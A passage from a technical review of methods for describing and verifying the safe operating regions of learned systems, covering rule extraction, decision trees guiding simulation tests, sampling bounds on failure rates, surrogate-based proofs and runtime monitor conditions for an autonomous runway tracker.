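A rule includes TP safe runs and FP unsafe runs, and leaves out FN safe runs and TN unsafe runs. One statistical method gave thresholds of 2.68 for both the mean and the median entropy, with 69% coverage and 9% error. The other gave 2.66 for the mean and 2.65 for the median, with 100% coverage and 26% error. Lowering the thresholds by just 0.02 and 0.03 almost tripled the share of unsafe runs admitted.

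This error is the share of unsafe runs that the rule includes, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the precision, which is the share of included runs that are safe. Precision also depends on how many runs are safe overall. If 500 of 1,000 runs were safe, the stricter rule would include 345 safe runs and 45 unsafe ones, a precision of 88%. If only 100 were safe, the same coverage and error would give 69 safe runs and 81 unsafe ones, a precision of 46%.

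The entropy rules beat the best rules about the robots' settings, which had 73% coverage and 29% error. But an engineer can choose a robot's settings before it moves, whereas the entropy of a run is known only once the run is over. Toscano-Duran and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding settings that produce a safe entropy to future work. Spreading the robots out more would not be enough, because the safe and efficient band is narrow, and above an entropy of about 2.75 the robots tended to block one another and stop.

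### Decision trees that steer the search

Each path through a decision tree is already a list of conditions, so it can be read as a rule without a separate extraction step. *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, 2019) used decision trees to describe failures and to find more of them. The system under test was an automated emergency brake with a camera that recognises pedestrians. Nine parameters defined each test: precipitation, fog, visibility, road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. A test counted as a failure if the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty but the car still hit the person at over 30 km/h.

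The algorithm alternates between a genetic search, which generates tests and runs them in a simulator, and a decision tree, which splits all the tests so far into groups with increasingly uniform results. Any final group in which failures outnumber passes becomes a critical region. The search continues inside the critical regions for five generations, and then the algorithm builds a new tree from all the results.

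In one example, 21% of the first 1,200 tests were failures. The first tree had one critical region, in which the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or faster, at an angle below 218.6°, on a bend with a radius of 10 to 40 m. The region held 230 tests, and 69% of them were failures. These made up roughly 63% of all the failures found by then. A later tree had three smaller regions, with failure rates of 63%, 71% and 83%.

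Over repeated experiments, the average critical region shrank from 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%, and the share of failing tests that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. These figures measure how well the trees fit their training tests, since Ben Abdessalem did not check the trees on separate tests. The failure rates inside the regions also come from a search that targeted failures, so they are not the chance that a randomly chosen test in the region fails.

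In 15 repetitions with equal time, the search found 731 distinct failures when trees guided it and 411 when they did not. But the guided search focuses on critical regions, and more than a third of the failures in the first example lay outside the critical region, where the next round did not search. A final tree can therefore describe one dangerous region precisely and miss another. Its regions are also boxes, so they have the same difficulty following slanted or rounded boundaries.

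Alhazen, which Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses new tests to check the tree. They built it for ordinary programs that read structured text. It breaks each input into grammatical elements, learns which elements accompany a failure, and generates more inputs that could confirm or refute the association. For the search program grep, it learned the rule that grep fails when a user combines the fixed-strings option with an empty search string. A rule that has survived such tests deserves more trust than one that only fits old tests. The approach suits a text format with a well-defined grammar better than a street scene, for which engineers would first have to decide what the elements are.

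### Formulas for failures that unfold over time

Descriptions of starting conditions miss failures that depend on what happens later in a run, for example when an oncoming driver signals a turn and then goes straight. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such failures in signal temporal logic, which adds the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic, each with a time window. For example, the relaxed requirement for TaxiNet is □[10, 30](*d* ≤ 1.5), which requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the line from second 10 to second 30.

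In one of Corso and Kochenderfer's experiments, a simulated car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. Every 0.18 seconds, the oncoming car either drives normally or does something unexpected. It may brake or accelerate, moderately or hard, switch its indicator on or off, or change whether it will turn. Normal driving has a probability of 97.6% at each step, and each of the more drastic events has a probability of 0.1%. Corso and Kochenderfer wanted a formula for sequences of events that lead to a collision and are reasonably likely, since a crash that requires a long series of unlikely events matters less.

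They used genetic programming, which evolves formulas much as a genetic search evolves tests. It starts with 1,000 random formulas and recombines and alters them for 30 generations. To score a formula, the software generates sequences that satisfy it and simulates each one. A sequence that ends in a collision scores its probability, any other sequence scores zero, and the formula's score is the average.

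Random sequences would rarely satisfy a strict formula, so the software builds the formula's conditions into the sequences it generates, restricting them as little as possible. An "always" condition constrains every step in its window. An "eventually" condition constrains one randomly chosen step and leaves the others free. For "A or B", the software makes one of the two true and leaves the other open.

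Sequences generated from the best formulas caused at least ten times as many collisions as those from the comparison method, which made unusual events more frequent. The collisions were also much more probable. The car in these tests followed handwritten driving rules, but the formula-based method only needs to simulate a system, so it could also test a learned one.

Every sequence that satisfies the formula should end in a collision, but the score is an average, so a formula that leads to a collision only some of the time can win if those collisions are likely enough. The score also doesn't increase when a formula covers other kinds of failure, so the result describes one likely way to crash, and its coverage of failures is unknown. The time windows are fixed, so a formula can place an event between seconds 2 and 4 of a run but has no compact way to place it two seconds after another event.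 Corso and Kochenderfer argue that such formulas translate easily into plain language, but only experiments with readers can confirm this.

### Maps of features that people have named

People don't always think in terms of test parameters. For example, a simulator may store a road as a series of coordinates, and a rule about the seventh coordinate could be accurate but mean nothing to an engineer. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) starts from features that people recognise. It tests a neural network that reads handwritten digits and another that steers a simulated car along a lane.

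To choose the features, several of the researchers independently labelled sample inputs, rated each feature on a scale and discussed their disagreements. They then looked for measurements that matched the ratings. For digits, the number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and a measure of gaps in the line correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The best correlation for smoothness was 0.05, and the raters agreed on it only 66% of the time. They dropped smoothness, so the maps could not directly show whether jagged digits caused failures.

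DeepHyperion uses two features of the inputs as the axes of a grid. It repeatedly picks an input from a random filled cell, alters it slightly and tests it. The altered input's features determine its cell, which may differ from the original's. If that cell is empty or holds an input that is further from failing, DeepHyperion puts the altered input there. This search spreads out to fill the grid, whereas most searches concentrate on the worst failures found so far.

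The failure probability of a cell is the share of all inputs generated there that failed. Zohdinasab and colleagues highlight a cell only if this share exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight inputs to qualify, even if all of them fail. The interval requirement guards against small samples but does not correct for bias in how the inputs were generated. They descend from inputs that the search kept because they were close to failing, so the probabilities do not apply to ordinary handwriting or roads.

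The digit maps had clear regions of failure. For the digit 5, thin figures that leaned left were very likely to fail. So were bold figures in which part of the stroke closed into a circle, making them look like a 6 or a 9. An engineer could respond by collecting more digits of both kinds.

The driving maps are harder to interpret. A map of the number of turns against the sharpest bend had no region with a high failure probability. Clear regions appeared only in maps that included the car's average position in the lane. In one, failure was likely when the car drove near the edge of its lane and its steering angle varied a lot. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of behaviour may characterise failures better than features of the road. But a failure in this experiment meant leaving the lane, and a car near the edge has almost left it. Such a map could be useful for a runtime monitor,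 but it describes an early stage of the failure more than a cause.

### Answers in words

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) is a program that answers questions about a learned component, such as "When does the controller move the robot at high speed?" Engineers can choose how detailed the descriptions in its answers should be. They give the program a vocabulary of named conditions with exact definitions. For example, "high" might mean above 90% of the values in some sample data.

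To give a guaranteed answer, Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes and computes a range for each box that contains all of the component's outputs. It discards boxes whose range rules out the behaviour in question and splits the others into smaller boxes. This keeps every relevant input, but may also keep some irrelevant ones because the ranges can be wider than necessary. The description therefore has full coverage but uncertain precision, like the box drawn around the ball. If the question contains the word "usually", Fanoos uses random samples instead and gives no guarantee.

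It then looks for named conditions that fit the remaining boxes, chooses specific conditions over vague ones, and removes any that add nothing. Where no name fits, it prints the numerical limits. Bayani and Mitsch asked when a controller that balances a two-part pole on a moving cart usually applied little force while rating its situation highly. The first answer was that the cart's position was near normal, which covered 61% of the relevant volume. When they asked for a less abstract answer, the leading item combined five conditions on the angles and speeds and covered 12%.

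The percentages measure how much of the behaviour a phrase covers, but not how often the phrase applies when the behaviour is absent. Bayani and Mitsch left out the second measure because it would take considerably more computation. The cart may be near its normal position in many other situations, and then the short answer would be a poor guide to the behaviour. Fanoos, like a readable copy of a controller, describes the outputs of a component rather than the failures of a system.

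Bayani and Mitsch tested the program in more than 130 simulated conversations with randomly generated questions. Requests for more abstraction generally produced shorter answers based on larger boxes, and requests for less had the opposite effect. The controls therefore work as designed, though no human users took part in the tests.

Language models can write descriptions without a prepared vocabulary. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, start from recordings of failures, with no simulator or list of parameters. Software first picks out the images around each failure in which the scene changes noticeably. A model that handles images and text summarises what happened and proposes a cause. A language model then sorts the proposed causes into named categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges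 the results into one list. Finally, it assigns each failure to the categories that fit.

Gupta and colleagues compared the output with experts' judgements on a set of robot failures in kitchen tasks. All eight of the experts' categories had a close match in the generated list, but the explanations of individual failures were less reliable. Another language model judged that 76% of these explanations agreed with the experts in simulated kitchens and 57% in real ones.

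The categories were still useful. For a robot that navigates offices by camera, they included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with these features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from evenly chosen places reduced it only to 34%. As with TaxiNet's retraining, the improvement shows that the new data filled a gap in the training data, but it doesn't show that the explanations were right. Gupta and colleagues warn that the models "may produce plausible but incorrect explanations" and recommend checking the explanations with simulations or causal tests.

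A log that contains only failures also cannot show which conditions make failure more likely. If glass doors appear in a fifth of the collisions, the robot may handle them badly, or the building may be full of them. To tell the difference, an engineer needs to know how often the robot passes glass doors safely. Without successful runs, the categories sort the failures but do not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

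### Conditions missing from the vocabulary

Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that Ben Abdessalem's trees can refer only to the parameters that control the tests. Zohdinasab's own maps can show only features that someone has named and measured, and Fanoos can use only its list of conditions and the numerical limits of the component's inputs and outputs. TaxiNet's test parameters did not include the aircraft's shadow, so a box or a tree built from those tests could at best identify clear afternoons as dangerous.

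A language model shown the camera pictures might mention the shadow, but it might also give an equally fluent explanation based on glare. The engineer would still need a test like Fremont and colleagues' simulation without shadows to find out which was right. Engineers could also add the shadow's length as a parameter so that a tree could use it in a rule, but they would have little reason to do so unless they already suspected the shadow.

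## Checking that a region description is true of the system

Engineers need to know how often a region description is wrong before they put it into an operating manual. They can't determine this from the surrogate model's accuracy alone, even if it is high, because the surrogate is only one of three approximations between the real system and the description.

### Errors between the system and the rule

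The simulator approximates the real aircraft or car, the surrogate approximates the simulator, and the rule describing the region approximates the surrogate. Suppose the simulator's result is wrong in 2% of conditions, the surrogate's result differs from the simulator's in 3%, and the rule's differs from the surrogate's in 4%. Some errors may cancel out, but in the worst case the rule is wrong about the real system in 9% of conditions. If the rule permits 30% of all conditions and every error consists of permitting an unsafe condition, the system fails in 30% of the permitted conditions.

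Average accuracy can also hide errors at the safety boundary. Far from the boundary, a surrogate's estimate of the margin can be wrong by several metres and still give the right verdict, but close to it a small error can turn a fail into a pass. For example, a surrogate has an overall accuracy of 98% if it is right only half the time in a band around the boundary containing 4% of the conditions, and always right elsewhere. An operator who works close to the permitted limits will often be in that band.

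Error allowances have a similar weakness. In *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) train a surrogate on half of their simulated runs and measure its errors on the other half. With 1,000 runs in the second half and a target of 95%, the allowance is the 951st smallest error. For a new run drawn in the same way, the true margin lies within this allowance of the prediction with at least 95% probability. A region counts as safe if its lowest predicted margin exceeds the allowance, and as unsafe if its highest predicted margin plus the allowance is negative. Otherwise its status is unknown, and the software splits it and takes new samples in each part.

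The 95% is an average over all conditions. Qin and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual condition would be much stronger but is hard to obtain without further assumptions. If all the misses fall in a band that contains 5% of the conditions, the true margin lies outside the allowance every time in that band. Splitting the space helps because each part gets its own allowance, but having many parameters can make the number of parts unmanageable.

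### Testing a fixed region with fresh runs

Engineers can bypass the surrogate's errors by testing the finished description directly against the simulator. They fix the region, draw *n* random conditions inside it and run the system in each. If the failure rate in the region were *e* or higher, the probability that all *n* runs pass would be at most (1 − *e*)^*n*. Requiring this probability to be no more than *d* gives

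*n* ≥ ln(1/*d*) / −ln(1 − *e*)

If that many runs all pass, the engineers can state with confidence 1 − *d* that the failure rate is below *e*. Confidence here means that a region with a failure rate of *e* or higher would pass the test with a probability of at most *d*. The table shows how long the test takes at 95% confidence when each run takes three minutes, as for the runway tracker.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs, all passing | Simulation time |
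|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 17 years |

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the shape of the region. If 299 runs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, whether the region is a tilted ellipsoid in ten parameters or a range of hours. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 688 runs, a little over twice as many. But at a given confidence level, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, so simulation alone rarely supports claims about very rare failures.

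The runs used to check a region must be new, because the software chose the region's boundary to fit the runs it already had. If a run fails and the engineers shrink the region to exclude it, they need another new set of runs for the smaller region. Each further attempt also raises the chance that a region passes by luck. Out of 20 regions that each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, about one will get through 299 runs without a failure. Engineers who expect an occasional failure can allow for one in advance, since 473 runs with at most one failure support the same claim as 299 with none.

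Conditions must also occur as often in the tests as they do in use. Suppose the system always fails in one kind of weather, which makes up 0.1% of the simulated tests but 5% of real operation. There would still be a 74% chance that all 299 runs pass, and the engineers would then report a failure rate below 1% for a system that fails 5% of the time. A claim about real runways also needs real runs, or separate evidence that the simulator's results match those of real runs.

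### Shrinking a region until it meets the bound

When a region fails the test, engineers need a systematic way to shrink it. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) add an adjustable number *ρ* to a classifier so that raising *ρ* always shrinks the predicted safe region. In support vector data description, for example, raising *ρ* reduces the radius of the enclosing ball.

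After training the classifier, they take a fresh calibration set of *n* runs. For each unsafe run in the set, they compute the value of *ρ* at which the boundary would pass through it. Setting *ρ* to the largest of these values leaves no unsafe calibration run inside the region, and the number of runs needed is the same as in the basic test. One unusual run can then determine the size of the whole region, however. To avoid this, they can use the *r*-th largest value instead, which leaves *r* − 1 unsafe runs inside, provided that

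Σ (from *i* = 0 to *r* − 1) C(*n*, *i*) *e*^*i* (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ *d*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. With *r* = 1, this reduces to (1 − *e*)^*n* ≤ *d*. For *e* = 1% and *d* = one in a million, a region with no unsafe runs inside needs 1,375 calibration runs. Carlevaro and colleagues used 10,320, which by their formula allows 51 unsafe runs inside.

The calibration runs must reflect the conditions in which the system will work, but the training runs need not. Engineers could therefore train a classifier in a simulator and calibrate it on real runs, if they could collect enough.

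In the main experiment, Carlevaro and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs in which a line of vehicles drives close together and the leader brakes. The parameters included the number of vehicles, their speed and spacing, the braking force and the quality of the communication link. A run was unsafe if two vehicles came too close, for instance within 2 m. The researchers tried three types of classifier with nine settings each. For *e* = 1%, the resulting regions contained from 825 to 5,378 of the safe calibration runs. All the regions had the same guarantee, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how many safe runs a region covers.

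The bound also differs from the basic test because it limits the share of all conditions that are both unsafe and inside the region, while the basic test limits the failure rate among conditions inside the region. In the smallest region, 51 unsafe runs would be 0.5% of the calibration set. But the region also has 825 safe runs, so an operator who stays inside it would face a failure rate of 5.8%.

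The reported results don't fully match the theory. On separate test runs, 15 of the 27 classifiers with a 1% target had a measured collision rate of 2% or more, and one reached 4%. With *d* at one in a million, this should practically never happen. The figures may actually be failure rates inside the regions, or the experiment may have broken one of the theorem's conditions. Even a derived guarantee is worth checking on fresh runs.

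Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, set a stricter requirement. Their region includes a condition only if the probability of safety under that particular condition is at least 1 − *e*, so a very safe interior cannot make up for a dangerous edge. Such a probability makes sense when the parameters leave something out, such as pedestrians who move at random. Write *p* for the overall share of safe runs, and *f*_S(*x*) and *f*_U(*x*) for how densely the safe and unsafe runs cluster around condition *x*. By Bayes' rule, the region consists of the conditions where

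ln( *f*_U(*x*) / *f*_S(*x*) ) ≤ ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) + ln( *e* / (1 − *e*) )

The left side determines a family of possible boundaries, and the right side selects one of them. If both kinds of run follow normal distributions, engineers can calculate the boundary exactly. In one of the paper's examples, the boundary is a hyperbola, which no box or ellipsoid would match.

The formula also shows how much a guarantee depends on the conditions of use. Suppose 90% of runs are safe and engineers set the boundary where the risk is 1%. If the share of safe runs falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk on the same boundary rises to 8.3%. Engineers rarely know the two densities. The paper instead estimates the left side with a support vector machine trained for several proportions of safe and unsafe runs at once, but the region is then only approximate.

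### Proving safety on the surrogate

The sampling bound also applies to a surrogate's errors. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022) trains a small neural network as the surrogate, to predict the shortest distance between a self-driving car and other road users during a run. Its inputs are test parameters such as another vehicle's speed, the amount of fog and the height of the sun. The paper then takes the surrogate's largest error, *λ*, over many random runs. If the surrogate was not trained on those runs, 688 of them are enough to say with 99.9% confidence that its error exceeds *λ* in less than 1% of conditions. The paper's more cautious formula requires 1,582.

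A verification tool for neural networks then tries to prove that the predicted distance minus *λ* stays above the required distance for every combination of parameters. The driving system is too large for such a proof, but the surrogate is small enough. If the proof succeeds, the driving system keeps the required distance in at least 99% of the simulated conditions.

This bound on the failure rate is no better than the basic test's. The proof can succeed only if every sampled run also passed, and those passes already support the same claim. But the surrogate also predicts a distance for every condition, so engineers can see where the system comes close to failing.

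Li and colleagues tested a driving system called LAV in ten cases, with a required distance of 0.1 m, and proved three of them safe. A failed proof does not show that the system is dangerous. In one emergency-braking case, the counterexample had a predicted distance of 5.49 m, far more than required, and blocked the proof only because *λ* was 6.87 m. The driving system may have been safe there, but the surrogate was too inaccurate to prove it.

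For unproven cases, maps divide the ranges of two parameters into a 20 by 20 grid and show the surrogate's worst prediction in each cell. When another car cut in ahead, no combination of the two distance parameters was enough for the surrogate to predict safety, because the other car's speed also mattered. The maps do not subtract *λ* from the surrogate's predictions, so the guarantee does not cover cells marked as safe.

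*QuantiVA* (2025) extends the method by splitting the parameter space when a proof fails. It computes Shapley values for the surrogate's predictions, finds the parameter with the largest average influence and halves that parameter's range. It then trains a new surrogate and attempts a proof in each half. Because the Shapley values only determine which range to halve, a misleading value may waste runs but does not make a proof invalid.

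The experiments used the driving system Interfuser in five traffic scenarios, most of them at two locations, with a required distance of 0.2 m. The proof succeeded over the whole parameter space in one emergency-braking case and one case of following a pedestrian. In a second emergency-braking case, *λ* was 8.21 m over the whole space but 1.32 m in the half where the sun was higher, and the proof succeeded in that half. Splitting the space also separated more dangerous conditions from less dangerous ones. At one pedestrian crossing, one half of the space contained 591 counterexamples and the other 144.

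*QuantiVA* counts five cases as safe, but this count includes conditions where the proof did not succeed and no sampled run failed. For those conditions, the only evidence is the kind the basic test gives.

### Checking an explanation against the model

Engineers also need to check readable surrogates against the models they imitate. Some surrogates imitate a model only near one input, and a reader can't tell from the surrogate how far from that input it stays accurate. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method of searching for a box around the input in which the surrogate's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's.

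The algorithm tests each candidate box with the formula for fresh runs. In a single test, establishing 99% agreement with 99% confidence requires the two models to agree at all 459 random points. If they disagree at any point, the algorithm looks for a new box that excludes it and tests again. Each new attempt adds a chance of passing by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard than the last to keep the total probability of a false pass below 1%. The first attempt takes about 510 points and the tenth about 980.

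Finding the largest valid box can be impractical. In the worst case, the number of model evaluations grows roughly as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for ten features and 155 million for thirty. The algorithm therefore finds boxes for single features and gradually merges them, which may not produce the largest box. In an artificial test with ten features, its boxes around a linear surrogate contained on average 53% of the nearby cluster of data points, compared with 14% for a method that expanded a small box step by step.

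Havasi and colleagues also tested surrogates that gave one feature no weight. The box was usually wide along that feature when the model did not use it and much narrower when the model did, which exposed the explanation as misleading.

The search took about 54,000 evaluations in the ten-feature test. These run quickly on a random forest, but at three minutes each they would take nearly four months. The method is therefore better suited to checking a surrogate of a single component than one of a whole simulated system. The points are also spread evenly through the box, so the 99% refers to the box's volume, not to the conditions that occur in use.

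Sampling always leaves room for rare errors. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, search for the largest one. They compare a new model *f* with a reference model *f*₀ that engineers already consider safe:

maximum deviation = max over *x* in *C* of *D*( *f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*) )

*D* measures the difference between two outputs, and *C* contains every input that the model might receive, however unlikely. For two decision trees, the software can easily compute the exact answer because it only has to compare outputs where a box from one tree overlaps a box from the other. Trees with 20 and 50 end points need at most 1,000 comparisons. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, the software can find the extremes of each function on its own. For large collections of trees, it computes upper and lower bounds. Wei and colleagues do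 not provide a specialised method for neural networks.

If engineers had such a limit on the error of a surrogate that predicts margins, they could trust every predicted pass whose margin exceeded the limit, even near the boundary. But they can't compute this limit when they can only run the simulator and observe its output.

A large deviation between a model and its reference can come from a flaw in either one. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model for predicting income differed most from its reference for people who reported capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The model's score dipped oddly in that range, probably because of an artefact. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave a group of applicants the same 65% probability of approval, while the new model distinguished between them sensibly. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate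 rather than proof of danger.

Engineers who have labelled data can also check whether the surrogate or the original model is right when the two disagree. In *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza studied a neural network that detects faults in the air supply of a metro train. They trained a decision tree as a surrogate, repeatedly raising the penalty for missed faults so that it would catch almost all of them. They then sorted the samples by which model was wrong.

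| Result | Normal samples | Faulty samples |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 292,282 | 5,955 |
| Only the network wrong | 47 | 90 |
| Only the tree wrong | 3,736 | 1 |
| Both models wrong | 1,279 | 0 |

The two models agreed on 98.7% of the samples. The 90 faults that the network missed and the tree caught make up only 0.03% of the samples, so they barely affect the average, but they may well be the most dangerous errors. Agreement also does not show that the models are correct. Of the network's 1,416 errors, 1,279 were false alarms that the tree also raised, so an engineer who examined only the disagreements would have missed 90% of the errors.

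Deé-Lukács and colleagues next fitted rules to the samples where only the network was wrong. One rule combines a narrow range of pressure at the discharge valve, an oil temperature between 66.6 and 70.2 degrees, and low pressure at the pneumatic panel. Engineers could use this rule to decide where to collect more data or add a safeguard, but they would first have to test it on fresh samples because it is itself a region description.

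### Failures outside a guaranteed region

A guarantee that a region is safe does not explain why the system fails elsewhere. When Carlevaro and colleagues raise *ρ*, the region's boundary moves to exclude the unsafe runs, regardless of what made them unsafe. Many of the conditions outside the region may also be safe.

In the driving experiments, Li and colleagues found flaws because the surrogate fitted badly. When LAV was following a pedestrian, one abnormal run out of 3,000 raised *λ* to 13.44 m. The simulation record showed that the car had stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason. The run had not violated the safety requirement, because a stationary car stays well clear of a pedestrian walking ahead. They discarded the run and retrained the surrogate. *λ* then fell to 0.71 m and the proof succeeded, but the guarantee covers LAV only when it does not stop at random.

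*QuantiVA* reports similar stops in Interfuser, including in the emergency-braking scenario that it could prove safe only when the sun was high. Finding the cause required examining the driving system's intermediate outputs. Interfuser brakes as soon as it detects a red light, even one unreasonably far away, because it cannot accurately judge the distance to the junction. An operator could use the proof to restrict the car to a high sun in that scenario, but the proof does not show that the car was stopping for distant traffic lights.

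## What region descriptions told engineers in practice

In the Interfuser case, software located the dangerous conditions and people worked out why they were dangerous. Similarly, in NASA's analysis of the runway tracker, SYSAI mapped how far the aircraft strayed under different conditions, and He and colleagues examined the camera images to work out why.

### Maps of the runway tracker's failures

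One map shows the aircraft's starting position and heading, with a red line marking the safety boundary at 40 feet. Engineers can use this map without much interpretation because its two parameters describe where the aircraft starts and which way it points.

SYSAI gave a success rate for each time of day but no reason why the afternoon was worse than the morning, so these results took more work to understand. He and Schumann print camera pictures from 8 a.m., 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. beside the results. The 8 a.m. scene is dark, and at 3 p.m. the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway. He and colleagues think the wing's shadow confuses the network and causes the afternoon drop.

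As with TaxiNet, no test parameter described the shadow, so SYSAI could not have identified it. Neither paper tests the explanation by removing the shadow, which Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet. All the runs in this experiment were also in clear weather, so the results could not show whether a cloudy afternoon would be safe.

For another map, He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image, with the aircraft always starting from the same position and heading. Their contrast scale ran from 0, the normal setting, to 1, a uniform grey picture. Very bright images led to large deviations, which He and colleagues consider obvious, but engineers could not have guessed the exact boundary. It is curved, so the brightness that the tracker tolerates depends on the contrast, and separate limits on the two would permit some bad combinations or forbid some good ones.

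He and colleagues also plotted where each run ended. Most of the failed runs veered left and finished in the grass. This is a clue to the mechanism, since random errors would presumably push the aircraft to both sides, but they don't follow it up. One run marked as unsuccessful ended where it began because the engine had run out of fuel. A rule learner given only the camera settings and the outcome would have counted this run as evidence against those settings, so someone had to look at the run itself to find the real cause.

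In the experiment with dirt on the lens, a black square 10 pixels wide represented the dirt. It had little effect in most positions but sharply reduced performance in a few areas, mainly towards the upper left. When the researchers laid a map of these effects over a camera picture, the most sensitive areas were near the horizon and near the front wheel. The researchers call this unsurprising, but they do not explain what the network needs from those parts of the picture.

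He and Schumann show the same map for a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. Engineers who compared only average scores would choose the first network and overlook the conditions in which the second is better.

### From regions to monitor conditions

He and Schumann used these results to write conditions for a runtime monitor. Their design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with components that engineers cannot fully verify. Engineers who follow it assume the network's output may be wrong and certify the monitor separately. He and Schumann add a check before the switch to the fallback, in case another network could cope with the current conditions.

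The monitoring program, R2U2, reads signals from the aircraft about once a second and evaluates temporal logic formulas. Several of these formulas come directly from SYSAI's maps.

| SYSAI's result | Monitor condition |
|---|---|
| Success rate at different times of day | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| Starting positions and headings that lead to safe runs | Start only inside a shape, such as an ellipse, fitted to them |
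| Dirt positions that defeat the first network | Switch to the second network when dirt appears there |
| Side of the runway where the second network makes large errors | Use the first network there |

The paper by He and Schumann gives the hours as numbers but leaves most of the other thresholds as symbols. The hours are therefore the easiest condition for an outsider to check, and the afternoon limit is later than the time either paper gives for the drop in success. Both papers use a threshold of 40 feet, and neither explains why their times for the drop differ.

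Shadows also depend on the season, the latitude and the direction of the runway, so a limit found under one set of simulated conditions may not suit another airport. On a cloudy afternoon, the limit might stop the aircraft unnecessarily. Knowing about the shadow, and not just the hours, lets engineers anticipate these cases instead of having to discover them by testing.

The condition for choosing between the networks has a different weakness. It depends on the aircraft's distance from the centre line, but the monitor takes this distance from the active network. If the second network is active and the aircraft drifts to the side where that network makes large errors, the network may underestimate the drift so much that its estimate never reaches the threshold for switching. He and Schumann also give the monitor data from a navigation system such as GPS, but they don't treat these measurements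 as verified, and the condition doesn't use them.

It is also unclear how much the switching helps. Both networks already worked satisfactorily in the full system, and He and Schumann report no runs in which the monitor switched between them.

People can make mistakes when they turn a region into a condition. In the written description of one switching rule, the system switches to the first network when that network is already active, but the formula beside it refers to the second network. An engineer who programmed the rule from the description would get a condition that does nothing.

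In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for systems that contain large general-purpose models, such as language models. Tests supply the failure modes and thresholds that a runtime monitor uses to decide when a verified controller should take over. They also want engineers to write down the conditions under which each learned component should be reliable, so that the component can report a degraded status when those conditions no longer hold. The paper is a research agenda. Any error in the thresholds obtained from testing would also affect the monitor's decisions.

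He and colleagues describe SYSAI's output as human-understandable, and He and Schumann describe it as valuable feedback for designers. Neither paper reports testing the maps with engineers. In the later study, the designers supplied finished networks, and He and Schumann do not describe any changes the designers made in response to the results. He and Schumann suggest designs that SYSAI could evaluate in future, including a second camera elsewhere on the aircraft and a network that takes several consecutive pictures as input. Engineers would have to think of such designs themselves, but could then use new maps to compare them.

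### Rules that exposed unreasonable tests

The tracker's afternoon failures came from a weakness in its neural network, whereas Jodat and colleagues were looking for failures that come from the tests. They checked their rules on two systems, the aircraft autopilot and a program that manages traffic on a home or small-office router. The router program divides bandwidth into eight classes and gives some of them priority, so that video calls don't freeze when traffic is heavy. Neither system is a neural network, so although the study shows how engineers can learn and check such rules, it doesn't show how well the rules would describe a learned system.

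One test takes about half a minute on the autopilot and four and a half minutes on the router, so Jodat and colleagues used surrogates to label many tests without running them. Because no single type of surrogate is best for every system, they trained seven types at once, including Gaussian processes, a random forest and a small neural network.

The method starts with a set of real test runs. If passes greatly outnumber failures, the software adds and runs tests that lie between known failures. It trains all seven surrogates on 80% of the results, measures their average error on the other 20%, and uses the most accurate one until the next retraining. That surrogate predicts a margin for each new test. If its average error is 2, the software counts a predicted margin of 8 as a pass without running the test, because the true margin should lie between 6 and 10. If the predicted margin is −1,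 the true margin could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the software runs the test and retrains the surrogates with the result.

Jodat and colleagues checked the labels on 12 requirements for systems that run quickly. With seven surrogates, 1.43% of the labels were wrong on average, compared with 1.99% for the best single type of surrogate. An average error is a weak safeguard, however, because individual errors can be much larger.

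They then trained a rule learner called RIPPER on the labelled tests. Their full comparison covered 16 test subjects, each a requirement for one of six systems, and measured the rules' quality on separate random tests. With several surrogates, the rules classified 83% of these tests correctly. The table shows the rules' average precision and coverage (which Jodat and colleagues call recall) for failures.

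| How the software chose tests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Near a boundary estimated by a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Near a boundary estimated by logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| At random | 57% | 83% |

The surrogates improved precision more than coverage. Even so, more than a quarter of the tests that the rules marked as failures passed. An engineer who excluded all of these tests as unreasonable would also exclude conditions that the system can handle.

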